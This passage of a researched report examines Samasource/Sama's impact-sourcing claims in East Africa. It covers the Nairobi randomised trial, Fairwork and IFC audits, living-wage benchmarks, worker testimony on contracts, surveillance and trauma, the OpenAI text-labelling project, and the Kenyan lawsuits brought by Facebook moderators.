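The company was a partner in the trial as well as its subject. It recruited the applicants, taught the course and decided whom to hire. Mehta, its senior impact manager, said in 2019 that the company wanted to use the results "as a proof point" for its business model. When the results came out, Gonzalez wrote that having MIT "validate our model" proved that business could do social good. Impact Investor reported the findings alongside praise from Rubio, a fund that had invested in the company.

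Samasource wanted a good result, and its managers could have treated people in the study better than ordinary recruits, though there is no evidence that they did. Mehta promised to publish the findings whether they were "good, bad, or ugly". The paper reports some that were awkward for the company, above all that its course produced no clear benefit without a job.

It is unclear who funded the trial. Neither the paper nor J-PAL's summary names a funder. Nor does *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, the research charity that carried out the fieldwork. Mehta called the trial "a significant investment for our company", so Samasource evidently contributed money or staff time. The Rockefeller and MasterCard foundations had supported Samasource more generally, but none of these accounts links their money to the study.

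The researchers do not report how much the programme cost per person, so nobody can compare it with a cash grant. The organisers of the Dadaab courses do not report a cost per person either.

### What the trial can say about camps and fair pay

The results do not necessarily apply to Dadaab. Everybody in the trial lived in Nairobi, had finished secondary school and spoke English. By the end, about 70 per cent of the control group had found some kind of work without Samasource. A refugee who needed a pass to leave the camp and a permit to take a job could not have looked for work as freely. A data-labelling job might be worth more to such a person, because the alternatives are worse, but the permit rules and the shortage of clients might also mean that a referral did not lead to a job.

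The training-only result is more relevant to the camps. The paper's tables label the course "SDB", evidently short for Samasource Digital Basics, which was also the name of the training arm behind the 2018 course in Dadaab. The Dadaab course was longer and focused on freelancing. Still, if people in Nairobi gained no clear benefit from a course that did not lead to a job, it is unsurprising that the Dadaab graduates had earned so little a year later.

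The trial also does not test whether Samasource paid fairly. It compares the company's jobs with what young people in Nairobi could otherwise find, which for many was very little. Control group members who had work earned roughly 19,000 shillings a month on average, estimated by dividing the group's average earnings by the share employed. Samasource's average package of $301 a month could be well above that and still too low for a family to live on.

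## Audits, ratings and whether the pay was a living wage

The trial did not establish whether the pay was enough to live on, and neither did Samasource's own reports, which mainly gave the number of people it had reached. Outside organisations later examined the company's evidence, working conditions and wages. Their findings concern workers in Nairobi, Kampala and Gulu rather than refugees in camps.

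### Counting the people "directly impacted"

By late 2012 Samasource claimed to have "directly impacted" 14,161 people, of whom 3,454 were workers and 10,707 were dependants, about three for each worker. Counting dependants is reasonable if a worker's pay feeds a household, but the total doesn't measure how much anybody received. It is also cumulative, so it includes people whose jobs have ended, and somebody who tagged photographs for two weeks counts as much as somebody who stayed for two years.

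By 2018 the total had grown to almost 50,000 people, according to the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars*. If each worker still had about three dependants, roughly 12,000 of them had worked for Samasource.

### The ImpactMatters audit of 2016

ImpactMatters, an organisation that checked charities' evidence about their results, audited Samasource in 2016. According to Vota, it found that only 32 per cent of a sample of former workers had completed Samasource's follow-up survey. Samasource based one of its main claims, that 85 per cent of former workers went on working or studying, on a survey of the same design. It gave the BBC a similar figure of 84 per cent.

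With so few replies, the true share is very uncertain. Suppose Samasource contacted 100 former workers and 32 answered, of whom 27 (85 per cent) were working or studying. The true share would be 27 per cent if none of the other 68 were working or studying, 61 per cent if half were, and 95 per cent if all were.

The missing answers could push the result either way. People who had run into financial trouble may have changed their phone numbers or avoided a former employer. But in the Nairobi trial, the people with jobs were at first the hardest to reach.

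Even if the 85 per cent figure were reliable, it would not show how many people found work or a course because of Samasource. By the end of the trial, 70 per cent of the control group had work without Samasource's help, and some of the others may have been studying. The two figures cover different years and use different definitions, but most of the 85 per cent might have found work or a course anyway.

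The claim about incomes has the same weakness. Samasource told a meeting in New York in 2017 that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. According to notes on its 2014 figures, Samasource measured wage increases at the time by comparing what recruits reported when they applied with what former workers reported in later surveys. Applicants had a reason to understate their earnings, because Samasource was looking for poor people. Many were also out of work when they applied, and incomes usually recover after that.

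Such a comparison can be misleading, because average earnings in the trial's control group grew to 3.6 times their starting level without the programme. By coincidence, Sama later advertised an average increase of 3.6 times for people who joined the company. The two figures cover different people and periods, but young applicants in Nairobi could evidently see their incomes multiply without a job at Samasource. The trial attributes a gain of 37 per cent to the company's programme.

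### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork, a research project run from the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB social science centre in Berlin, rates companies on working conditions. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, applied its method to Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda. Fairwork gives up to two points for each of five principles:

- Pay: workers earn at least the minimum wage for all hours worked, and, for the second point, a living wage.
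- Conditions: the company protects workers from risks such as strain and traumatic material, and provides paid leave and a safety net.
- Contracts: terms are clear and last as long as the project, and long-serving staff can get permanent jobs.
- Management: the company prevents bullying and retaliation, and limits surveillance and the collection of workers' data.
- Representation: workers can organise freely, and then have a real part in decisions or a recognised union.

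A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. The researchers read company documents, question managers and interview workers. Outside reviewers score the evidence separately, and everybody then agrees on a provisional result. The company sees this result and may submit more evidence or change its policies before publication.

Fairwork gives a point only when it has enough proof, so a missing point does not necessarily mean the company broke the standard. A low score can reflect bad conditions, poor records or a refusal to let researchers in. Fairwork's interviews are also too few and not random enough to show what share of workers had a given problem.

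### From no points to five in 2023

In early 2023, Sama invited Fairwork to assess it and gave the researchers considerable access. They spent two weeks in East Africa that April and May, visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, watched people at work and saw internal documents. They conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these, but the researchers also found current and former workers through personal contacts without telling the company.

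Sama did not pay for the study and had no veto over its findings. But it had closer ties to the project than an ordinary subject would, because some of its senior managers took part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the intergovernmental body that supported the research.

In the first results, Sama appeared to meet none of the ten standards, although since 2020 it had held B Corp certification, a label for companies that meet social and environmental criteria. The researchers found unpaid overtime, heavy surveillance, fear of managers and contracts of one or three months. Senior managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were.

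Fairwork gave Sama these findings in August 2023. By December the company had made or promised 24 changes, and its published score was 5 out of 10. It promised to raise every base salary to its living-wage recommendation from 1 September, pay for all overtime and offer longer contracts on long projects. It also limited the working week to 45 hours, or 58 with overtime.

Sama deserves credit for acting quickly on criticism it could have ignored, and Cant and colleagues estimated that about 4,000 workers would get rises of up to 15 per cent. But some of the five points were for policies only a few months old. The researchers had also helped bring about the changes they were scoring, so they had some interest in seeing those changes succeed.

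### The fall to three points in 2025

Fairwork (2025) published its second assessment in December 2025 and gave Sama 3 out of 10.

| Principle | First findings, 2023 | Published score, 2023 | Published score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

This time Sama agreed to take part but did not let the researchers visit its centres or survey all its staff. The researchers found 32 current and recent workers through unions, workers' organisations, other contacts and a public appeal. People with complaints are more likely to answer such an appeal, so the second group may have been unhappier than the first. But Sama could have corrected any imbalance by allowing the survey.

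The company lost its second point for pay because its method of calculating a living wage left dependants out of the cost of food. It lost the second point for conditions because workers on casual contracts did not get the paid leave and private health insurance that colleagues on fixed-term contracts had.

Sama kept its point for contracts because it matched their length to projects, which was a clear improvement on 2023. It had promised to make one-year contracts the default but had not done so, and it offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Workers got no severance pay when a fixed-term contract ended without renewal. Some workers waited "on the bench" for another project, with no wages or benefits.

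Sama had a new policy on freedom of association but had not recognised any independent body of workers. It had written rules against harassment and trained staff in them, though workers still described bullying and favouritism. Fairwork therefore gave it no points for management or representation.

In 2025, Fairwork gave points only for practices already in place, and it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. The 2023 score might also have been lower under that rule, so the drop from five points to three does not mean that conditions had worsened.

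Fairwork did not apply the rule very strictly to overtime. Workers again said they had to work unpaid to correct tasks, attend meetings and meet targets, a problem Sama had promised to solve in 2023. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count these activities as paid work, and Fairwork accepted the new wording as enough for the first pay point, although only payslips and time records could show whether the policy worked.

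Sama made or promised 22 changes during the second assessment. New mothers would not have to work night shifts for at least five months after returning to work, and many workers coming back from the bench would be entitled to sick leave immediately. The company also promised that a worker's history of complaints would not affect contract renewal. These changes would matter to the workers affected, but most cost much less than paying a living wage or providing permanent jobs.

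### What the International Finance Corporation checked

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, examined Sama before either Fairwork assessment, while considering a $10 million investment in the company's expansion in Uganda. The IFC's *Environmental & Social Review Summary* (2022) describes visits to Kampala, Gulu and two sites in Nairobi from 14 to 16 September 2022.

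IFC staff met the chief executive and the managers responsible for personnel, social impact and the Ugandan business. They interviewed members of the health and safety committees in both countries and a sample of employees in Uganda. They also read Sama's policies, monitoring records and audit reports. The summary mentions no similar sample of employees in Nairobi, where most of the staff worked, and its scope does not include a comparison of wages with living costs.

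In three days, auditors can inspect the buildings at four sites and check that policies exist. They are much less likely to discover unpaid overtime or fear of managers, especially if the people they interview sit on official committees. Just seven months later, workers described both to Fairwork's researchers, who had found some of them without the company's help.

### How to calculate a living wage

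A minimum wage is a legal limit, which a government may set well below what a family needs. A living wage starts with the family's costs. In the Anker method, which Sama said it used, researchers price a basic but decent life in a particular place, including food, housing, schooling, health care, transport and a small amount for emergencies. The calculation is:

living wage = (monthly cost for a family ÷ number of earners) + taxes and compulsory deductions

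The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025) shows how this works for towns outside Kenya's big cities:

1. A family of five needs 56,762 shillings a month.
2. The family has 1.69 full-time earners, meaning one person in full-time work and another who does about two-thirds as much. Each full-time earner must therefore take home about 33,590 shillings.
3. Tax and other deductions come to about 7,070 shillings, so the living wage is 40,655 shillings before deductions.

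How much a worker needs to earn depends heavily on the number of earners in the household. A single parent supporting the same family would have to take home all 56,762 shillings, so a living wage would not be enough. A young worker living alone could manage on much less. Most participants in the Nairobi trial were young and unmarried, but people who got jobs at Sama often began to support parents and siblings.

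There seems to be no independent Anker-method benchmark for Nairobi. The coalition's page on Kenya lists only Lake Naivasha and rural Kericho. Sama did its own calculation for its Kenyan offices, which were in Nairobi. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) gives the result for 2022 as 27,469 shillings a month. The article uses the same interviews as Fairwork's first assessment, so the two are not independent evidence.

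Sama's figure looks too low. The Global Living Wage Coalition (2023) put the living wage in rural Kericho at 26,932 shillings in June 2022, only 2 per cent below Sama's figure for Nairobi. Rent alone should make Nairobi considerably more expensive than a farming district. If Sama was already leaving dependants out of the food costs in 2022, that would help explain the small gap. It would also be an odd omission for a company that had once counted three dependants per worker among the people it helped.

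### Pay at the time of the trial

In their trial paper, Atkin and colleagues put average pay at Samasource's Nairobi centre at $301 a month, including benefits. They call this generous, at about 2.5 times Kenya's minimum wage. Entry-level staff typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, or 198 hours, so the package was worth about $1.52 an hour. If each shift included an unpaid hour of breaks, the package was worth $1.71 for each hour worked.

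Workers took home less than $301, because that figure included benefits such as health care, a pension and meal subsidies. In its summary of the trial, J-PAL puts salaries alone at 2.5 times the minimum wage, with benefits on top. That appears to be a mistake, since the paper's multiple matches the full $301. The BBC reported daily pay of about $9 in 2018, or about $198 for 22 days. The later date and experienced staff, who raise the average, may explain some of the difference.

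The closest benchmark in time, for October 2020, is in IDH's *WageIndicator Typical Family Methodology* (2024), which gives a living wage of 54,000 shillings, or $486, for Kenya's Coast region. IDH is a Dutch organisation that promotes sustainable trade, and the WageIndicator Foundation collected the prices through surveys and visits to shops and markets. Samasource's whole package was 62 per cent of that living wage, and $9 a day would have been 41 per cent.

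This does not prove that Samasource's average pay in Nairobi was that far below a living wage. The benchmark is for a different region, and WageIndicator's method seems to give higher results than Anker's. *Living Wage Update Report* (Medinaceli, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) gives an Anker figure for Lake Naivasha of only 35,518 shillings, almost three years later and after considerable inflation. The $301 package was worth about 33,500 shillings at the exchange rate IDH used, so it may have matched an Anker living wage for a smaller town in 2020. Take-home pay was probably still too low for a typical family in the capital.

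### Pay from 2022 to 2025

The later evidence is better because it gives base salaries in shillings. Sama publicly promised all its employees a living wage, but its managers treated the figure as a guide. One worker showed Muldoon and colleagues a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, 13 per cent below Sama's living-wage figure for 2022. Another earned 28,000, slightly above that figure, and a third said newcomers started on 20,000.

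A senior manager said that all staff reached the benchmark once the company included benefits, average bonuses and performance payments. But a living wage should be what a person earns in a normal working week, and workers cannot rely on a bonus that depends on meeting targets to pay their rent. An unpaid Saturday shift of five or six hours on top of a normal 45-hour week also cut a worker's real hourly pay by about 11 per cent.

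The pay rises promised from September 2023 should have brought base salaries up to Sama's own figure of 27,469 shillings. A rise of 15 per cent, the largest that Cant and colleagues mention, would have brought the worker with the payslip almost exactly to that amount. A newcomer on 20,000 shillings would have needed a rise of 37 per cent, so either few people earned so little or some stayed below the recommendation.

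In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3 per cent, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings. Independent benchmarks were higher, even for places probably cheaper than Nairobi. The table compares these benchmarks with Sama's lowest salary before deductions. The comparison relies on the assumption that this salary was no higher in 2023 than just before the 2025 increase.

| Place and year | Living wage, shillings a month | Sama's lowest Nairobi salary | Salary as a share of the living wage |
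|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Naivasha, 2023 | 35,518 | 30,120 at most | 85% at most |
| Lake Naivasha, 2025 | 40,655 | 30,805 | 76% |
| Rural Kericho, 2025 | 34,604 | 30,805 | 89% |

The rural figure comes from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025). In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama the living-wage point because the company had promised to pay the wage Fairwork recommended. Even then, a comparison with the living wage for Lake Naivasha would have shown that the recommended wage was probably too low for Nairobi.

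Comparing take-home pay gives much the same result. Deductions on the Kericho living wage are about 14 per cent. On Sama's lower salary they might be 13 per cent, which would leave the worker with around 26,800 shillings a month. An earner near Lake Naivasha needed about 33,590 and one in rural Kericho about 29,680. A family with 1.69 earners, all on Sama's lowest salary, would have taken home about 45,300 shillings a month, well short of the 56,762 it needed near Lake Naivasha.

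Sama's lowest salary was still 1.9 times the legal minimum, which WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) gives as 16,113.75 shillings for cleaners and general workers in Nairobi from November 2024. A salary of 2.5 times the minimum, a multiple the trial paper calls generous, would have been about 40,300 shillings, almost exactly the living wage for Lake Naivasha.

In Uganda, Sama seems to have let its living-wage standard fall behind prices. Its recommended living wages for 2022 were 877,072 Ugandan shillings a month in Kampala and 819,495 in Gulu. Its lowest salaries in the two cities were the same amounts until August 2025, when it raised them by 4.7 and 3.8 per cent. Sama had promised in 2023 to use the Anker method for future salaries, but apparently had not updated these amounts in three years.

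Other employers in the industry were probably no better. One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10 to 15 per cent more than similar firms, and workers who had worked elsewhere told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama was among the better employers. Sama's pay could therefore be good by industry standards and still too low to support a typical family.

### Would higher pay have distorted the local market?

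Janah defended the company's wages to the BBC in 2018. Samasource was looking for people who earned about $2 a day or less, and it paid them about $9 a day. She said that paying "substantially more than that" would "throw everything off" and could raise the cost of food and housing where its workers lived. By this reasoning, if some households suddenly have much more money to spend and landlords cannot quickly build more homes, rents may rise for everyone, including people who don't work at Samasource.

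That can happen when an employer is large compared with the community around it, but Samasource was small. In 2018 it had slightly more than 1,000 workers in its Nairobi building, about three-quarters of them from slums. Kibera, the largest slum, had hundreds of thousands of residents. If 750 workers all lived there and each got another $100 a month, the extra spending would be less than 40 cents a month per resident, assuming a population of 200,000. That is very unlikely to affect rents across the area, though it might on a few streets where many workers live.

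Gulu is a more plausible case, because it has only about 200,000 people and Sama was one of its largest formal employers. But by 2025 Sama had only around 300 workers in all of Uganda. The company's own claims also weaken Janah's argument, because if pay could rise from $2 to $9 a day without disrupting the market, it is unclear why a further rise to $12 would disrupt it.

Higher wages might have changed who got the jobs. Better pay attracts applicants with more education and other options, and managers may prefer them to the people an impact-sourcing company intends to help. This may already have been happening at Sama's existing wages, since 30 of the 46 people in the 2023 interviews had at least a bachelor's degree, though the group included managers. Sama could have limited the problem by continuing to select applicants who had low incomes and lacked formal work.

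High pay can also draw teachers or office staff away from local employers, who must then raise wages or lose people. This hurts the employers but benefits their workers. In a city with many unemployed school leavers, the employers should be able to fill most vacancies.

A better argument for restraint is that higher wages could mean fewer jobs. A payroll that covers 1,000 people at 30,805 shillings would cover only about 760 at the Lake Naivasha living wage. The other 240 might have no work, and in the trial much of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have been unemployed. Someone who wants to reduce poverty could reasonably prefer to employ more people at the lower wage.

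But a company's payroll can grow if clients pay more or owners accept lower profits. Brookings (2016) estimates that impact sourcing saves clients 66 to 82 per cent compared with work done in smaller American cities. Work that costs $100 in those cities would cost $18 to $34 through impact sourcing. If workers' pay is half of that price, as a rough estimate from Samasource's earlier accounts suggests, raising pay by a third would add $3 to $6 to the price. Clients would still save about 60 to 79 per cent.

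Economists also point out that higher pay does not necessarily reduce employment when workers have few other job options. Their employer can pay them less than their work is worth to it, and may keep hiring at a higher wage because each worker still brings in more than they cost. Sama's managers said in 2023 that staff often stayed for more than five years, although the company wanted them to move on after three or four. Staff might have stayed because they had few alternatives, or because Sama paid better than its rivals.

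Sama's main difficulty was probably competition from other outsourcing firms. Muldoon and colleagues argue that clients can move a contract to another part of the world over small differences in unit cost. A senior employee similarly told them that pay was below the living wage because "this is a business", and did not mention local rents. If Sama alone had raised its pay by a third, its prices might have risen by about a sixth, and clients who cared little about social impact could have left. Clients could reduce that risk by requiring every supplier to pay a living wage. A Kenyan law could do the same within the country, but firms abroad could still charge less.

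## What workers reported in interviews, the press and court

Workers' own accounts show whether they expect to have a job next week, which figures on monthly pay do not. Many accounts of working for Sama are much less favourable than the results of the randomised trial. The accounts come mainly from annotators in Nairobi and Gulu, and from moderators who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi. None describes work in a refugee camp.

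### How the researchers found workers

The main academic study, by Muldoon and colleagues, draws on the 46 interviews that Fairwork's researchers held with workers and managers at three centres in Nairobi and Gulu in 2023. They interviewed 26 men and 20 women, most of them aged between 26 and 35. Nineteen were Kenyan, 17 were Ugandan and ten had other nationalities. The researchers later spoke again to a smaller group, mainly about harassment and discrimination.

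Sama invited most of the participants and provided its own meeting rooms. The researchers asked for men and women from a mix of jobs and shifts, but did not know how else the company chose people. Some participants said managers had invited them personally. Workers on short contracts had good reason to be careful about what they said there.

The researchers also interviewed current and former workers they had found independently, and kept their names from Sama. This group may have been unusually critical, because it included moderators who had lost their jobs and people whose contracts Sama had not renewed during attempts to form a union. The article does not give the group's size and seldom indicates which group a quoted worker belonged to, so readers usually cannot tell whether a worker made a complaint in Sama's own meeting room, where it would be harder to dismiss as a former employee's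 grievance.

### Short contracts and unpaid waiting

Senior managers told the researchers that most employees might be on one-year contracts. But most of the workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. One worker, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week and did not want to think about what would happen, because so many people depended on the income.

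Unpaid waits "on the bench" between projects sometimes lasted months. Managers said there might be 1,000 people on the bench at any time, along with 2,000 who had completed the AI 101 course and 40,000 applicants. Sama had 2,000 to 4,000 employees in East Africa, so there was perhaps one experienced person waiting for every two to four at work. One worker said colleagues skipped lunch and worked extra hours to avoid being benched next. The 2,000 people with training but no job were in much the same position as the trial's training-only group, which gained no clear benefit from the course.

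Ugandan workers on the lowest pay scale reported monthly base salaries of 620,000 to 800,000 Ugandan shillings, all below Sama's own living-wage figure of 819,495 for Gulu. A worker on 800,000 who spent three months of the year on the bench without pay would average 600,000 a month, 27 per cent below that figure. Some workers borrowed at high interest to cover their expenses, and one said that a whole month's salary had gone on repaying loans.

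### Targets and monitoring

The working day ran from 8 am to 6 pm, with 20 minutes for tea and 40 for lunch. Many workers travelled for one or two hours each way. Software recorded whether they were working, idle, looking at another website or in the bathroom. One worker said that toilet visits came out of the same hour of breaks, and that anyone who needed longer had to stay after the shift to meet the target.

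Managers judged workers on attendance, time worked and accuracy. A worker who missed the day's target might have to stay an extra hour without pay, and one who kept missing targets could lose the job within six weeks. Many managers believed that clients wanted this discipline, but some of the better conditions the researchers saw existed because a client had asked for them.

Sama agreed to stop using screen-monitoring software after it saw the findings. Some workers later confirmed that the company was making the changes it had promised, though Fairwork could not confirm all the changes in 2025.

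### Hiring, promotion and harassment

Sama advertised that it promoted its own staff and treated women equally, but some workers said that advancement depended on managers' favour. One said that a woman had been promoted three times in six months because a manager liked her. Workers at two centres alleged that male managers had demanded sexual relationships in return for jobs or job security. Another worker said that managers had put several pregnant friends on the bench shortly before their due dates to avoid paying three months' leave.

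These serious allegations come from anonymous workers, and Muldoon and colleagues cite no court or official investigation that tested them. The researchers heard no reports of unequal pay between men and women. After seeing the findings, Sama began a "zero tolerance" campaign against sexual harassment and violence.

A supervisor in Gulu said that the centre now hired only graduates for entry-level jobs, and another manager there said that graduates understood the work faster. This makes commercial sense but conflicts with the purpose of impact sourcing. In early 2023 Sama reported that, of the people it had hired in Nairobi under its impact-sourcing criteria, 70 per cent had previously lived on less than $1.90 a day and 76 per cent had been unemployed or underemployed. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different cities and a graduate can also be poor and out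 of work.

### What workers liked about the jobs

Many workers in Fairwork's 2023 fieldwork were grateful for their jobs. They used their wages to study, pay off debts, buy small assets and support their families. Many thought they had learned useful office and communication skills, although several said annotation skills were useful only at other annotation firms. One worker, who had lived on the street for two years, was glad to be at Sama but would not have hesitated to leave for something better.

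These accounts fit the trial's finding that a referral to Samasource raised earnings. They also give some support to Janah's claim to the BBC that the company raised people's pay from about $2 a day to $9. The figures are the company's own, but workers who said the job had changed their lives had evidently gained more than a slightly better wage.

### Labelling violent text for OpenAI

The best-known account of Sama's annotation work concerns a small project for OpenAI. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text in November 2021. Many described sexual abuse, violence or hatred. Around three dozen workers in Nairobi labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such material. It later built the detector into its chatbot, ChatGPT, to stop harmful text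 before a user saw it.

Perrigo read payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers. All four said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed much of what they said about their conditions.

| Subject | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
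| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker could not get individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

The payslips make Perrigo's pay figures fairly reliable for the people who did most of the labelling. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. The workload is less certain. A target of 250 passages leaves just over two minutes for each, and a 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read, so workers could have met the target only if most passages were short.

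OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

Sama's work for OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. Sama said OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the pilot had begun, and that its East African staff objected. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the work, which was bad publicity from an article about Sama's Facebook moderators.

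The decision protected the workers from further harm, but most moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs. The basic monthly salary for the most junior staff was $170. One worker recalled telling the company's personnel staff that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### What the gap between $12.50 and $2 shows

OpenAI's contracts set a fee of $12.50 an hour, and workers took home about 11 to 16 per cent of it. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders.

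As a made-up example, suppose nine labellers each cost Sama $2 an hour including tax and benefits, two analysts cost $3 each and a team leader costs $4. If Sama bills only for the labellers, at $12.50 each, it receives $112.50 an hour and spends $28 of that, or about 25 per cent, on the team. The other $84.50 must cover the office, software, counselling, managers and sales staff before Sama makes any profit, so the two hourly rates alone are not enough to work out how much was left.

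Sama may also have received less than $12.50 for each hour it paid for. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would cover 12,000 hours at that rate, or about 37 nine-hour shifts for each of the 36 workers. The project lasted from November to March, long enough for many more shifts than that. Unless some workers joined late or spent part of their time on other projects, Sama was paying for hours that it could not bill.

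At these rates, OpenAI could have paid for a large wage rise at little extra cost. Another dollar an hour for every labeller would have raised the lowest take-home pay by about three-quarters. If Sama had passed on the whole cost, OpenAI's bill would have risen by just over 8 per cent.

### How Samasource recruited Facebook moderators

Samasource began moderating Facebook posts in 2019, and its promise to reduce poverty helped it recruit. Daniel Motaung, a recent graduate from South Africa who wanted to lift his family out of poverty, applied without knowing what a content moderator was. In *How a man from the Free State came to take on Facebook*, Motaung (2023) recalls that Samasource seemed to offer a future to "individuals exactly like me".

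For *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo (2022) interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees. Motaung said the company explained what he would be watching only after he had moved to Nairobi and signed a confidentiality agreement. Several others said nobody had warned them, and two had answered advertisements for "call center agents". Sama replied that it had since made its induction "more transparent about what to expect".

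The moderators were often not the people impact sourcing was intended for. The company needed speakers of particular African languages who would move to Kenya, and some of those it found had already held skilled jobs. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) profiles a moderator who had taught science to university students. Bot Populi's *Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan* describes another as a former senior reporter on an Ethiopian newspaper. Such people may still have needed the work badly.

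Moderators were supposed to decide within 50 seconds whether each item should stay on Facebook. At least two resigned after doctors diagnosed conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety or depression, and others said they could not afford a diagnosis. A former counsellor told Perrigo that managers regularly refused requests to give moderators breaks, because breaks reduced output. Sama said it invested heavily in wellness programmes.

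The company also said it had audited moderators' pay and found it to be double the local living wage. That was roughly true of foreign staff, who earned about 60,000 shillings a month before tax, including a relocation bonus. Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour, or around 33,000 shillings a month, which was only about a fifth more than Sama's own living-wage figure for 2022.

### Motaung's dismissal

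In July 2019 Motaung and more than 100 colleagues formed a group called the Alliance. They asked for double pay and better conditions, and threatened to strike if managers did not respond seriously within seven days. Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Samasource suspended Motaung and then dismissed him on 20 August for gross misconduct. In its letter, the company accused him of acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and of endangering its relationship with Facebook.

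Motaung denies bullying anyone and says he was preparing papers to register a union. Three participants told Perrigo that an executive had made them choose between the Alliance and their jobs. Sama says there was no strike or labour action, and that it dismissed three people for breaking workplace rules. Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal for belonging to a union or planning to join one. Whether Motaung's dismissal was lawful therefore depends largely on whether the bullying accusation was the company's real reason for it.

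Motaung also lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. Foreign moderators risked losing their right to stay if they challenged their employer. Kenyan moderators said managers had reminded them that the company could easily replace them.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022. According to MediaWell, the allegations included forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. A separate group of 185 former moderators is seeking compensation over the end of Sama's moderation work in early 2023, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports the claim that Meta told Majorel, another outsourcing firm, not to hire people who had worked for Sama.

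Sama replied that it had followed Kenyan law "in every aspect", had announced the closure at a staff meeting and had consulted employees in group sessions. Meta argued that it had not employed the moderators and that Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court had no power over a foreign company.

The court rejected Meta's challenge to its jurisdiction in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024, so both cases could go to trial. DW reported that a judge did find Meta not in contempt of court. None of these rulings decided whether Motaung's dismissal was illegal or whether anyone had committed human trafficking.

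HapaKenya (2026) reported in April that moderators were seeking more than $1.6 billion in compensation and that legal experts expected the cases to continue after Meta ended its contract with Sama. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

The dispute was still unresolved on 17 November 2026, when Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, described it as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for people it had never formally employed. Perrigo had reported on 9 November that Sama was liquidating its assets and that the company blamed lawsuits. This made the question of Meta's responsibility more urgent, because Sama may have little left to pay the moderators if they win.

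### Whether any moderators were refugees

None of these accounts identifies a moderator as a refugee. Some moderators came from Ethiopia, and at least one took the job during the civil war there, but this does not show that they were refugees. Samasource advertised in several countries for people willing to relocate, and Motaung had a work permit, which refugees in Dadaab had almost no chance of getting. Criddle and Murgia of the Financial Times reported that several employees were left without permits when the moderation work ended. A few moderators may have been refugees, but the moderators' testimony is evidence about migrant and Kenyan workers in Nairobi.

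### Workers' own research and organisations

Some former employees have published accounts through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their workplaces with help from academic researchers. Gebrekidan's *Content moderation* (2024) describes moderators who coped with trauma through drug use and self-harm. Her experience helped her understand what colleagues told her, and probably made them more willing to talk. She also had a personal stake in the dispute because she had lost her job in the January 2023 redundancies.

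Gebrekidan writes that Meta ended the moderation contract without warning and that 260 people lost their jobs. Sama said it had chosen not to renew the contract, and news reports put the job losses at about 200. Moderators had less direct knowledge of the negotiations between the two companies than of what the job had done to them.

Richard Mathenge worked for Sama for two years as an annotator and team leader. In *Data Workers Organizing*, he presents a film about the African Content Moderators Union, which he helped to found. More than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed the union in May 2023 with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Mathenge's demands include living wages, training and better chances of promotion, all of which Sama claimed to provide.

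The Data Labelers Association represents workers across the industry, many of whom never worked for Sama. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, said he had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to severe confidentiality agreements. These agreements make accounts like Asia's harder to collect, because workers may fear legal action if they speak. In February 2026 the association held a large event in Nairobi to recruit members and help them tell their stories.

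### What testimony adds to earnings data

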